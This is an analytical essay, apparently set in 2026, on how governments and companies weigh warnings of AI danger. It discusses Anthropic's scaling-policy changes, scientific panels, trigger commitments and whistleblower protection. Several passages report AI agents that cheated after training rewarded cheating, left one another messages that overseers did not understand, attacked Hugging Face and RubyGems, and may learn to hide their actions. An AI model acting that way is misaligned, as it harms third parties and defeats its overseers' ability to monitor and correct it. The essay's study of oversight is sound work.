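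By 5 December, Congress had not passed the proposed ban and California's lawsuit was unresolved. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. If courts agree, other companies will have a reason to take early signs seriously even without a new law.

### The case against the warnings

Two days after Amodei's September essay, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. He signed the accord two weeks later. In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Trump may have come to take the danger somewhat more seriously. It is also possible that he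 accepted only measures that required him to give up little, just before an election in which AI had become an issue.

David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI until March, has made the most detailed case against the warnings. In 2025 he accepted that losing control of AI and mass unemployment were legitimate worries, but said there was no evidence for the level of alarm, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning it wanted rules that would protect it from competitors. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that simple rules could exempt startups.

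Large companies can benefit from regulation even when the danger it addresses is real. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that audits are a fixed cost that large companies can absorb but startups cannot. Malone News compares AI regulation with the American meat inspection law of 1906, which the biggest meatpackers had reason to welcome because it burdened their smaller rivals. But the danger was real, as Upton Sinclair had just shown by exposing filthy conditions in the big meatpackers' plants.

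In a post on 13 September, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces, Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down without asking for permission. He argued that their two companies were so far ahead of the field that they needed no help from government. He also thought the risk of lawsuits and customers' dislike of unpredictable products already gave them good reasons to be careful.

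This argument is strong for short delays. Amodei has since said that Anthropic, without a new law, postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. The argument is weaker for the year or two that Amodei wants. Townhall, which supports Sacks, puts Meta's openly available models about four months behind the best closed ones. If Meta kept up its pace, a company that stopped for a year would lose its lead after about four months.

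A longer slowdown would therefore require rivals to cooperate, which carries a legal risk. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The suit may fail, but it may still make AI companies hesitate to tell one another their plans. That would make a slowdown harder to coordinate. In the earlier example, the ten companies could withdraw their product only if each expected the others to do the same.

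Other critics think Anthropic is contributing too much to the danger. The Next Web reported on a statement of 18 November, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it. Amodei concedes part of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

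### How interests affect a warning's credibility

A warning is good evidence of danger only if the person giving it would probably have stayed silent if there were no danger. Suppose a company would issue a warning 90% of the time if a danger were real, and 60% of the time if it weren't, because warnings help it recruit staff and win favourable rules. Its warning multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5, which raises a 10% probability to about 14%. Suppose also that an employee would resign in protest 10% of the time if the danger were real and 1% of the time if it weren't. That resignation multiplies the odds by ten, which raises the same 10% probability to about 53%.

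This holds only for an employee chosen in advance. If a company has 1,000 such employees, about ten will resign even when there is no danger, and reporters will write about them. Coxon's resignation was costly to him, but readers also need to know how many colleagues saw the same evidence and stayed.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and both its reputation and its business could gain from safety rules. Its statements about danger are therefore weaker evidence than its six-week delay, which gave rivals time to catch up. Even the delay is ambiguous, since Sacks would say that customers want reliable products anyway. OpenAI's admission that its own agents had attacked another company is more convincing, because it exposed OpenAI to lawsuits. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so OpenAI could not have hidden all of it.

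Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in startups can gain from lighter regulation. He acknowledges that he hasn't seen the companies' unreleased models. Politicians on both sides were campaigning for the November elections. Common Dreams is a progressive outlet, while Townhall and Freedom Bunker are conservative, and each chose quotations that supported its case.

Sacks also questions METR's independence, saying it has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation. Ties to Anthropic might give it a motive to make OpenAI look bad, but OpenAI's own report matches the investigators' account on the main facts. Townhall adds that some of Anthropic's investors pay for AI safety campaigns. This could be a scheme to gain from regulation, or the investors may fund both the company and the campaigns because they are worried about AI.

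The people who know most about unreleased systems usually work for the companies that sell them. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says that officials often don't know what questions to ask and so need the industry's help (Chalfant 2026, in *Debatable*). The best way to avoid relying on the companies is to use evidence that outsiders can check. The investigators could read more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts, but nobody can similarly inspect Hubinger's reasons for putting the chance of extinction above 10%.

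### When the threat was specific

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to replace their encryption faster. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and did not reveal their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but they brought forward the replacement of their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027.

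Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies quickly backed the government's call in a joint statement, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, repeated its advice to finish the most important replacements by January 2031 and recommended "a measured approach" for most users.

Specialists can check a flaw in an encryption method mathematically, so the government did not have to trust the companies' judgement. Replacements were also ready. The US standards agency NIST had begun looking for them in 2016, because future quantum computers might break existing encryption, and it published the first standards in 2024. The NSA already required new equipment to comply from 2027 and planned to retire older systems by 2030, according to InfoCom's *Η NSA ζητεί άμεση επιτάχυνση της μετάβασης στη μετακβαντική κρυπτογραφία* (2026).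 Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* reports that the internet company Cloudflare said 73% of the human traffic reaching its network was already protected. The rapid agreement in December therefore depended on ten years of preparation for quantum computers rather than for AI.

The companies also had less to lose from this warning than from one about their own models, which could lead to limits on what they sell. Here they were asking others, as well as themselves, to upgrade equipment.

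People can agree quickly on a problem and still be slow to protect against it. Qryptonic (2025), a security company, cites NIST as observing that an earlier change of encryption standard took 23 years. The NSA also warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later, and replacing the encryption won't protect the copies they already hold.

The new standards may also have weaknesses. On 30 November Anthropic had published a theoretical quantum-computer attack on the mathematics behind two of them. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, experts said the attack fell far short of breaking either standard. The NSA wants new equipment to have enough memory and processing power to change methods again. Collingridge similarly advised choosing technology that people can still correct when they learn more.

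### Whether it takes a disaster

Many people who worry about AI expect governments to act only after a warning shot. In August 2026, researchers who favour an immediate halt to the most advanced AI development argued that such an event might never come. They said a warning shot would work only if it happened early enough, was sudden and surprising, and made a strong impression. The public would also have to blame AI for it and turn against further development, and somebody would need to have a suitable policy ready.

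Few events would meet all these conditions. If terrorists used AI to start a pandemic, investigators might never prove that AI had helped, and governments might want more AI to prepare for the next one. If AI helped hackers shut down a power grid, companies could argue that defenders needed better AI too.

There are eight conditions, including that the event happens at all. If each had a 70% chance of being met, independently of the others, a given type of event would meet all eight only about 6% of the time (0.7⁸). With ten types of event, the chance that at least one met all eight would be about 45%. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because people may find each new AI incident less surprising than the last.

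The Hugging Face attack was a better warning than most of the imagined events. It was sudden, AI was clearly responsible, and it surprised even the people who investigated it. But it hurt nobody, so most people had little reason to remember it. A former head of the US cyber security agency CISA, writing in Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), says that AI incidents are "easy to dismiss" when they cause no serious harm. OpenAI responded mainly with stronger safeguards and more monitoring, which fits the prediction that companies will react to a warning by investing in defences.

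Another writer concerned about AI disagrees, arguing that no disaster is needed. On this view, many politicians do not yet understand the danger and will act once they see that it threatens them personally. Governments grasped what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one. Open letters and harmless incidents may therefore be enough to persuade them.

The nuclear comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because governments understood the bomb early and responded first by building it. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament but couldn't agree on the terms. A government that believes superintelligence is possible may likewise try to get it first. One reader also objected that most people change their minds about danger through vivid experience rather than argument, though a realistic scenario or a film might provide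 that experience.

The events of 2026 support part of each argument. Concern spread widely within ten weeks of an attack that killed nobody, and California had passed SB 53 before the attack. But the main national response was a voluntary accord. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book calling for a halt to superintelligence research, argues that a shock mostly helps people who already have a plan. Its example is the American officials who had wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and used the attacks as an opportunity to do so.

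### Testing the comparison with the pandemic

In 2020, when Krakovna compared a slow AI takeoff with the pandemic, the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that AI would leave more time. Most institutions had taken about two months to respond to the virus, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. He thought that was too slow for a virus but quick enough for a danger that develops over years.

The White House accord took 70 days, which is close to Shah's two months. But the accord contains only promises, whereas in March 2020 governments closed schools and businesses. Shah had expected something like this because he doubted that AI would produce a single crisis that forced faster decisions.

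It is also less clear than it was in 2020 whether there are years to spare. Amodei said in September that misaligned agents might be able to do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months. Shah's argument still holds if Amodei is wrong, but if he is right, a 70-day response would use up between a fifth and two-fifths of the available time. Governments have had more than three years since the extinction statement, so a shortage of time cannot explain why they had prepared so little by July 2026.

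Shah's other main objection was that people can prevent dangerous AI from being deployed but can only limit the damage from a new disease. He expected the basic causes of misbehaviour to stay much the same as AI improved, which would let developers learn from weaker systems. Krakovna replied that people can also prevent some pandemics, for instance by making laboratories safer.

The record supports Shah's view of the causes. In the 2020 discussion, he mentioned a boat-racing program that had learned to collect points by circling instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's 2026 report uses a boat-racing program with the same fault to explain why its agents cheated. OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have made the agents more likely to try similar methods. But developers had known about the problem for a decade and still hadn't prevented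 the attack, so a problem that is preventable in principle can go unsolved while companies compete.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, predicted in 2020 that the subject would become politicised and that dangerous AI systems would find human allies who would block an effective response. The subject has since become partly politicised. Sacks now says that Democrats want AI rules to build a "surveillance and censorship state", and Democrats accuse Trump of failing to restrain the industry.

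Even so, the parties have not divided as clearly as they did over the virus. According to Freedom Bunker, a Democrat and a Republican jointly proposed giving the government power to shut down AI products, and senior senators from both parties have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. No evidence has emerged that AI systems recruited political allies, as Dai feared they would, and people with their own reasons to oppose regulation have been enough to slow it.

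Krakovna reviewed *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* after the Omicron variant appeared, and stood by its comparison between the pandemic and AI. Canada and Britain, she noted, had banned some travel when Omicron was already spreading within their borders. She also found no significant new effort to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, although covid-19 might have come from a laboratory. But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. This gave her some hope that smaller AI disasters would teach institutions to respond better, at least to warnings like ones they had seen before.

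Institutions can learn this way only from incidents they hear about. Every government could watch Omicron spread, but almost nobody outside OpenAI knew about the RubyGems attack until two months after the attack on Hugging Face. Since then, Anthropic and Meta have also reported attacks by their agents, and Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators regular access. These are signs of improvement, but reporting and outside access will help less if Cotra is right that future agents will be better at hiding what they do.

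Krakovna had also expected people to dismiss the danger until very late and to accuse anyone who wanted early action of panicking. Trump's "hoax" remark fits that prediction. But she did not foresee that the heads of several leading AI companies would publicly call for a slowdown before AI had caused a major disaster. These executives still disagree with their critics about how much to slow down, and if they did slow down, their rivals would not be required to do the same.

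## Methods for agreeing sooner, or acting before agreement

The quick response to the encryption warning in December 2026 depended on ten years of preparation. People have also tried to prepare for more contested dangers by setting up scientific panels, promising to act if certain signs appear, and making it easier for experts and employees to speak up. Some of these methods help people agree sooner, while others let them take sensible precautions without agreement.

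### Scientific panels

Governments set up the IPCC in 1988. Its authors assess published climate research, and other experts and governments comment on their drafts. Authors and government delegates then meet to review the summary for policymakers line by line. Every government present must accept each sentence, but the authors can refuse wording that contradicts the full report.

A government that has been through this process can hardly claim later that it never accepted the findings, but the process also lets it bargain over every sentence. In 2014, some governments objected to charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, so the charts appeared only in the full report.

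Scientists can also be too cautious without pressure from governments. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because their profession values restraint. In 2007, for example, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out the possibility that ice would flow faster from Greenland and Antarctica in future, which researchers could not yet model. The IPCC warned that 59 centimetres was not an upper limit, but anyone who saw only the numbers would have taken it for one. Its next report included faster ice flow and gave a range of 26 to 82 centimetres, for slightly different dates and scenarios.

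A panel that needs everyone's consent tends to leave out whatever its members can't agree on, which for a new danger may include the worst outcomes.

Two newer panels assess AI.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Latest report | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Experts | More than 100 | 40, from every UN region |
| Led by | Yoshua Bengio | Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa |
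| Subject | Risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage them | Benefits as well as risks, including effects on jobs, rights and inequality |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |

Neither panel needs governments to approve its wording. That makes its reports quicker to write and harder to weaken, but governments have not committed themselves to the findings as they do with the IPCC's summaries.

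The United Nations panel has a mandate to record both scientific consensus and disagreement. Its preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. This is more honest than claiming unanimity, but a minister can't tell from a general disclaimer which findings the members dispute. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the UN (2026).

Bengio leads both efforts, and they draw on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. It may still be useful politically. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion among people who follow AI policy. Participants thought international forums were converging on a common list of risks, partly because of the two reports.

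Governments had their first chance to respond to the UN panel together in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN lists four areas of emerging agreement from the meeting:

- AI has great promise if countries weigh its benefits against its risks.
- Poorer countries need investment in computing power, data and skills.
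- AI must respect human rights and protect children.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of the four is specifically about keeping control of highly autonomous AI, although the panel had just warned that reliable methods for doing so were lacking. Two weeks after the meeting, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the meeting, only governments made building countries' capacity their top priority. Most other groups put safety first. The American delegate emphasised adoption and economic growth, while the EU delegate stressed the need for an independent scientific baseline.

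A country can want capacity first and still take the danger seriously. The panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most advanced models, so they would need more capacity before they could judge a warning for themselves. But the shared assessment of the ozone layer had fed into treaty negotiations, and there were no such negotiations in Geneva. The panel's co-chairs also chose not to recommend policies, because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Somebody else therefore has to turn the findings into proposals, and the UN has so far authorised only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027.

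### Promises to act on a sign

A trigger commitment is a promise by a company or government to take a specified action if it observes a specified sign. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) works through an example.

Suppose tests show that an AI model could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. The company must then ensure that even determined users can't get this help from the model, and that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the company can't do both, it must not release the model or even store it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development as its models approached this capability.

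People can accept this promise even if they disagree about timing. Those who think such a model will arrive soon can expect safeguards soon, and those who think it will never exist expect to pay for little more than testing.

Anthropic adopted the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic promised to pause training or release if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but it dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea and had since joined Anthropic, led the change.

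The sign turned out to be hard to recognise. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models had begun to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which are easier than helping someone build a weapon. Suppose that every dangerous model would pass such a test, and so would 90% of harmless ones. A model that failed would then be safe, but a pass would raise the probability that a model is dangerous only from, say, 10% to 11%.

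Better tests take longer, and by the time a large laboratory trial finishes, more powerful AI models are already available. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large laboratory trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026).

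Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, governments and other companies would see the danger and act. Governments moved slowly, and the company decided it could not achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. For example, the research organisation RAND thinks it is currently impossible to protect a model from theft by the most capable states. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

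Williams and Freund point out that the old policy also tempted the company to conclude that a model fell just short of dangerous, because declaring it dangerous would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause.

Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with making the company's models much harder to trick into helping with weapons, since the work involved many teams that would otherwise have had other priorities. Anthropic kept those safeguards.

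Critics mostly objected to the broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that it was better to drop the promise openly than to break it quietly later, but that people had relied on it and will now find it harder to trust AI companies. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that Chris Painter of METR worried instead that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

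It is unclear how firm the promise ever was. The previous version said Anthropic might relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. But Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, says in the discussion there of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He argues that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Evan Hubinger, who had defended the policy in 2023, replies that he always said its success depended on governments turning such policies into law, which he now considers very unlikely.

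In the example of the ten companies selling a dangerous product, a company that promises to withdraw whatever the others do loses 6 if too few of them join it. A better design is to promise to withdraw once seven others have signed the same promise, because the company then loses nothing if they don't sign. Anthropic now does something slightly similar by promising to try to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable. But conditional promises also need an outsider to decide whether the warning sign has appeared and to check that everyone who signed keeps their word.

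Anthropic has replaced some of its promises with public goals, and it judges its own progress towards them. In October 2026, it reported that it had met one goal nearly three months early by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026). It can also change the rules easily, and it revised the new policy three times between February and the end of May.

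In November, Anthropic postponed training its next model. Amodei said no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company can evidently slow down without having promised to, but rivals and governments can't plan around a delay that it may end at any time. Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors probably didn't expect the delay to cost it much.

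Vague promises also make it easy to move the threshold later. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks which signs people in 2020 would have chosen as reasons to pause AI development, and argues that deceptive behaviour would have been one. AI systems have since shown it. Asking this question later is a useful check on whether people have got used to a danger, but anyone choosing the signs afterwards can pick ones that have already appeared.

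### Alarms with more than one level

Until recently, the WHO could either declare an international emergency or not. In January 2020, its divided emergency committee asked the organisation to consider an intermediate level of alert.

A single alarm serves people poorly if some of their precautions are more burdensome than others. It may make sense to buy tests when the chance of a disaster is 4%, but to close schools only when it reaches 40%. An alarm that sounds at 40% comes too late for buying tests. If it sounds at 4%, there will usually be no disaster, and people may start to ignore it.

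Governments amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024 to add a second level, the "pandemic emergency". The amendments took effect in September 2025, although the United States rejected them. WHO can declare a pandemic emergency when an infectious disease already qualifies for the older alarm and meets four further conditions:

- It has spread widely in several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
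- It is overwhelming health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing serious social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires fast, coordinated international action across governments and societies.

WHO therefore doesn't have to wait until hospitals are full. But the new level is above the old alarm, and the committee in January 2020 had wanted one below it. Negotiators considered such an "early action alert" but left it out of the final text.

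The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, would attach an action to the new alarm. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, tests and treatments they were producing, and would donate at least half of that share. This is a trigger commitment, and unlike Anthropic's promise, it has an outside body decide whether the sign has appeared. The agreement has not taken effect yet. Countries can't sign it until they adopt an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the products made from them, which they had planned to finish by May 2026. After that, 60 countries must ratify it.

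Extra levels don't help if people don't know what to do at each one. From 2002 to 2011, the United States had a colour-coded terrorism warning system with five levels. It never fell below the middle one, and it gave ordinary people little idea of what to do differently when the colour changed.

### Better scientific advice

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry tried to make scientific advice more open to challenge. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026) broadly accepts its recommendations, but in some cases offers less than the Inquiry asked for.

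| Hallett's recommendation | Government's answer in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Invite the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to send representatives to SAGE from the start | Already agreed |
| Keep a register of experts and refresh it through open calls | The register exists, and selection will improve during 2026, but open calls are a longer-term ambition |
| Publish technical advice and minutes at the earliest opportunity | Publish as soon as practicable, unless doing so could cause harm |
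| Give advisers clear terms, security advice and pay where necessary | Some support exists, and a review of the terms will finish by 2027 |

Open calls could bring in people whom the existing advisers don't know, which might have helped with the narrow membership that Leon Danon complained about. GO-Science worries that a very long list would be hard to use in a crisis, but it could sort the applicants beforehand.

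The government's answer on publication leaves more room for the old problem to return. Hallett accepted exceptions for matters such as national security and personal safety, but the government would also consider how mature the advice is, the state of public opinion, and whether releasing it could do harm. Ministers who feared a panic could have used those reasons to withhold SAGE's unanimous advice of 13 March 2020, when outside criticism might have been most useful. Still, publishing every early guess is also risky, because people may copy a mistaken one.

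Publication lets outsiders find a panel's mistakes, but the panel can also avoid some of them by changing how it asks for opinions. The Delphi method, for example, keeps the first speaker from starting a cascade.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed a method that also gives some experts more weight than others. The experts first answer test questions whose answers the organisers already know, giving a range for each. Experts count for more in the final estimate if their ranges are narrow but still contain the true answer about as often as they should.

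In 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues applied Cooke's method to the melting ice that the IPCC had struggled with. They combined the judgements of 22 experts and estimated that if the world warmed by 5°C, the sea had at least a 5% chance of rising more than two metres by 2100. Coastal planners can use such an estimate even though the experts did not agree on a model of the ice. But nobody can check the estimate for decades, and an expert who does well on test questions about existing ice sheets may be wrong about their future. The same is true of AI forecasters who are good at predicting test scores.

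### Protecting people inside companies

Advisory panels can't assess evidence that a company keeps to itself. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called on AI companies to let staff raise concerns without fear of retaliation. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

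California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It protects certain employees who report that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the developer has broken no other law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report.

The new protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who keeps the computers running and notices AI agents leaving one another messages might not qualify. Legal protection also helps only people who realise they have seen something important, and those in charge at OpenAI did not know what the agents' messages meant.

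Aviation has a system better suited to puzzling early signs. Since 1976, the US space agency NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses and mistakes from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. Regulators generally waive penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days. Because the reports go to one outside body, its analysts can spot a fault that each airline has seen only once. A similar body for AI might have connected the attack on RubyGems with later events at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. But people choose whether to report, so the number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is. It is also hard to tell how much the reports have improved aviation safety, since aircraft and training improved over the same period.

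### How much evidence to require

In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that governments should base AI rules on evidence and help produce more of it. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to share more information, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers who look for flaws. One reason to insist on evidence is that a rule aimed at the wrong danger burdens everyone without making them safer, and may be hard to remove.

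In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell accept that evidence is essential, but warn that demanding too much of it before acting would lead governments to systematically neglect some risks. AI companies hold much of the evidence and decide what to release. Researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and there is no record of a harm that has never happened. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also called for more research to delay regulation.

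That history shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that everyone who asks for evidence wants delay. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to start gathering evidence immediately, while the tobacco companies tried to create doubt about existing evidence.

The two papers overlap more than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for regulation that would help people identify and study the risks, including independent assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Most of these would also fit the programme of Bommasani and colleagues. The harder disagreement is about expensive restrictions, such as stopping a company from training a model. Someone has to decide whether the company must first show that the model is safe or the government must first show that it is dangerous. When neither can show much, as with Anthropic's biology tests,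 that decision determines whether the restriction applies.

### What to do while people disagree

Some measures are worth taking on either view because they reveal whether a danger is real. In the earlier worked example, the danger had a 10% chance of being real. A precaution with a total cost of 60, including the damage it did, wasn't worth taking because it would prevent 500 of harm only if the danger was real.

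Suppose a test would detect half of all real dangers and never raise a false alarm. It then has a 5% chance of detecting one, in which case people take the precaution and gain 440 (500 − 60). The test is therefore worth up to 22 (0.05 × 440), even though the precaution isn't worth taking without the test. The same test was worth nothing when the precaution did no damage, because people should have taken the precaution whatever the result. Gathering evidence is most useful when precautions have large downsides and the result could change what people do, provided it arrives in time for the precaution to work.

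A rule can provide access without producing much information. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme in which AI developers give the US government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't mention testing and gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond deciding which models the scheme covers. The government has separate agreements with several companies to test their models, but it isn't clear whether it will coordinate the two efforts.

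Reversible measures are also easier to support when people disagree. A company that keeps a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, on its own computers can publish them later. Once it publishes them, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and the company can't take them back. Waiting a few months to learn more keeps both options open. But outside researchers and small companies can't use the model in the meantime, and the wait achieves little if a competitor publishes an equally capable one.

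A legally reversible rule may still last for decades if officials and companies build their work around it, which is Collingridge's problem applied to regulation. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by making the rule expire unless they renew it. They would then have to review the evidence, but opponents would also get regular chances to let a useful rule lapse, perhaps after a few years in which the rule itself had prevented the harm.
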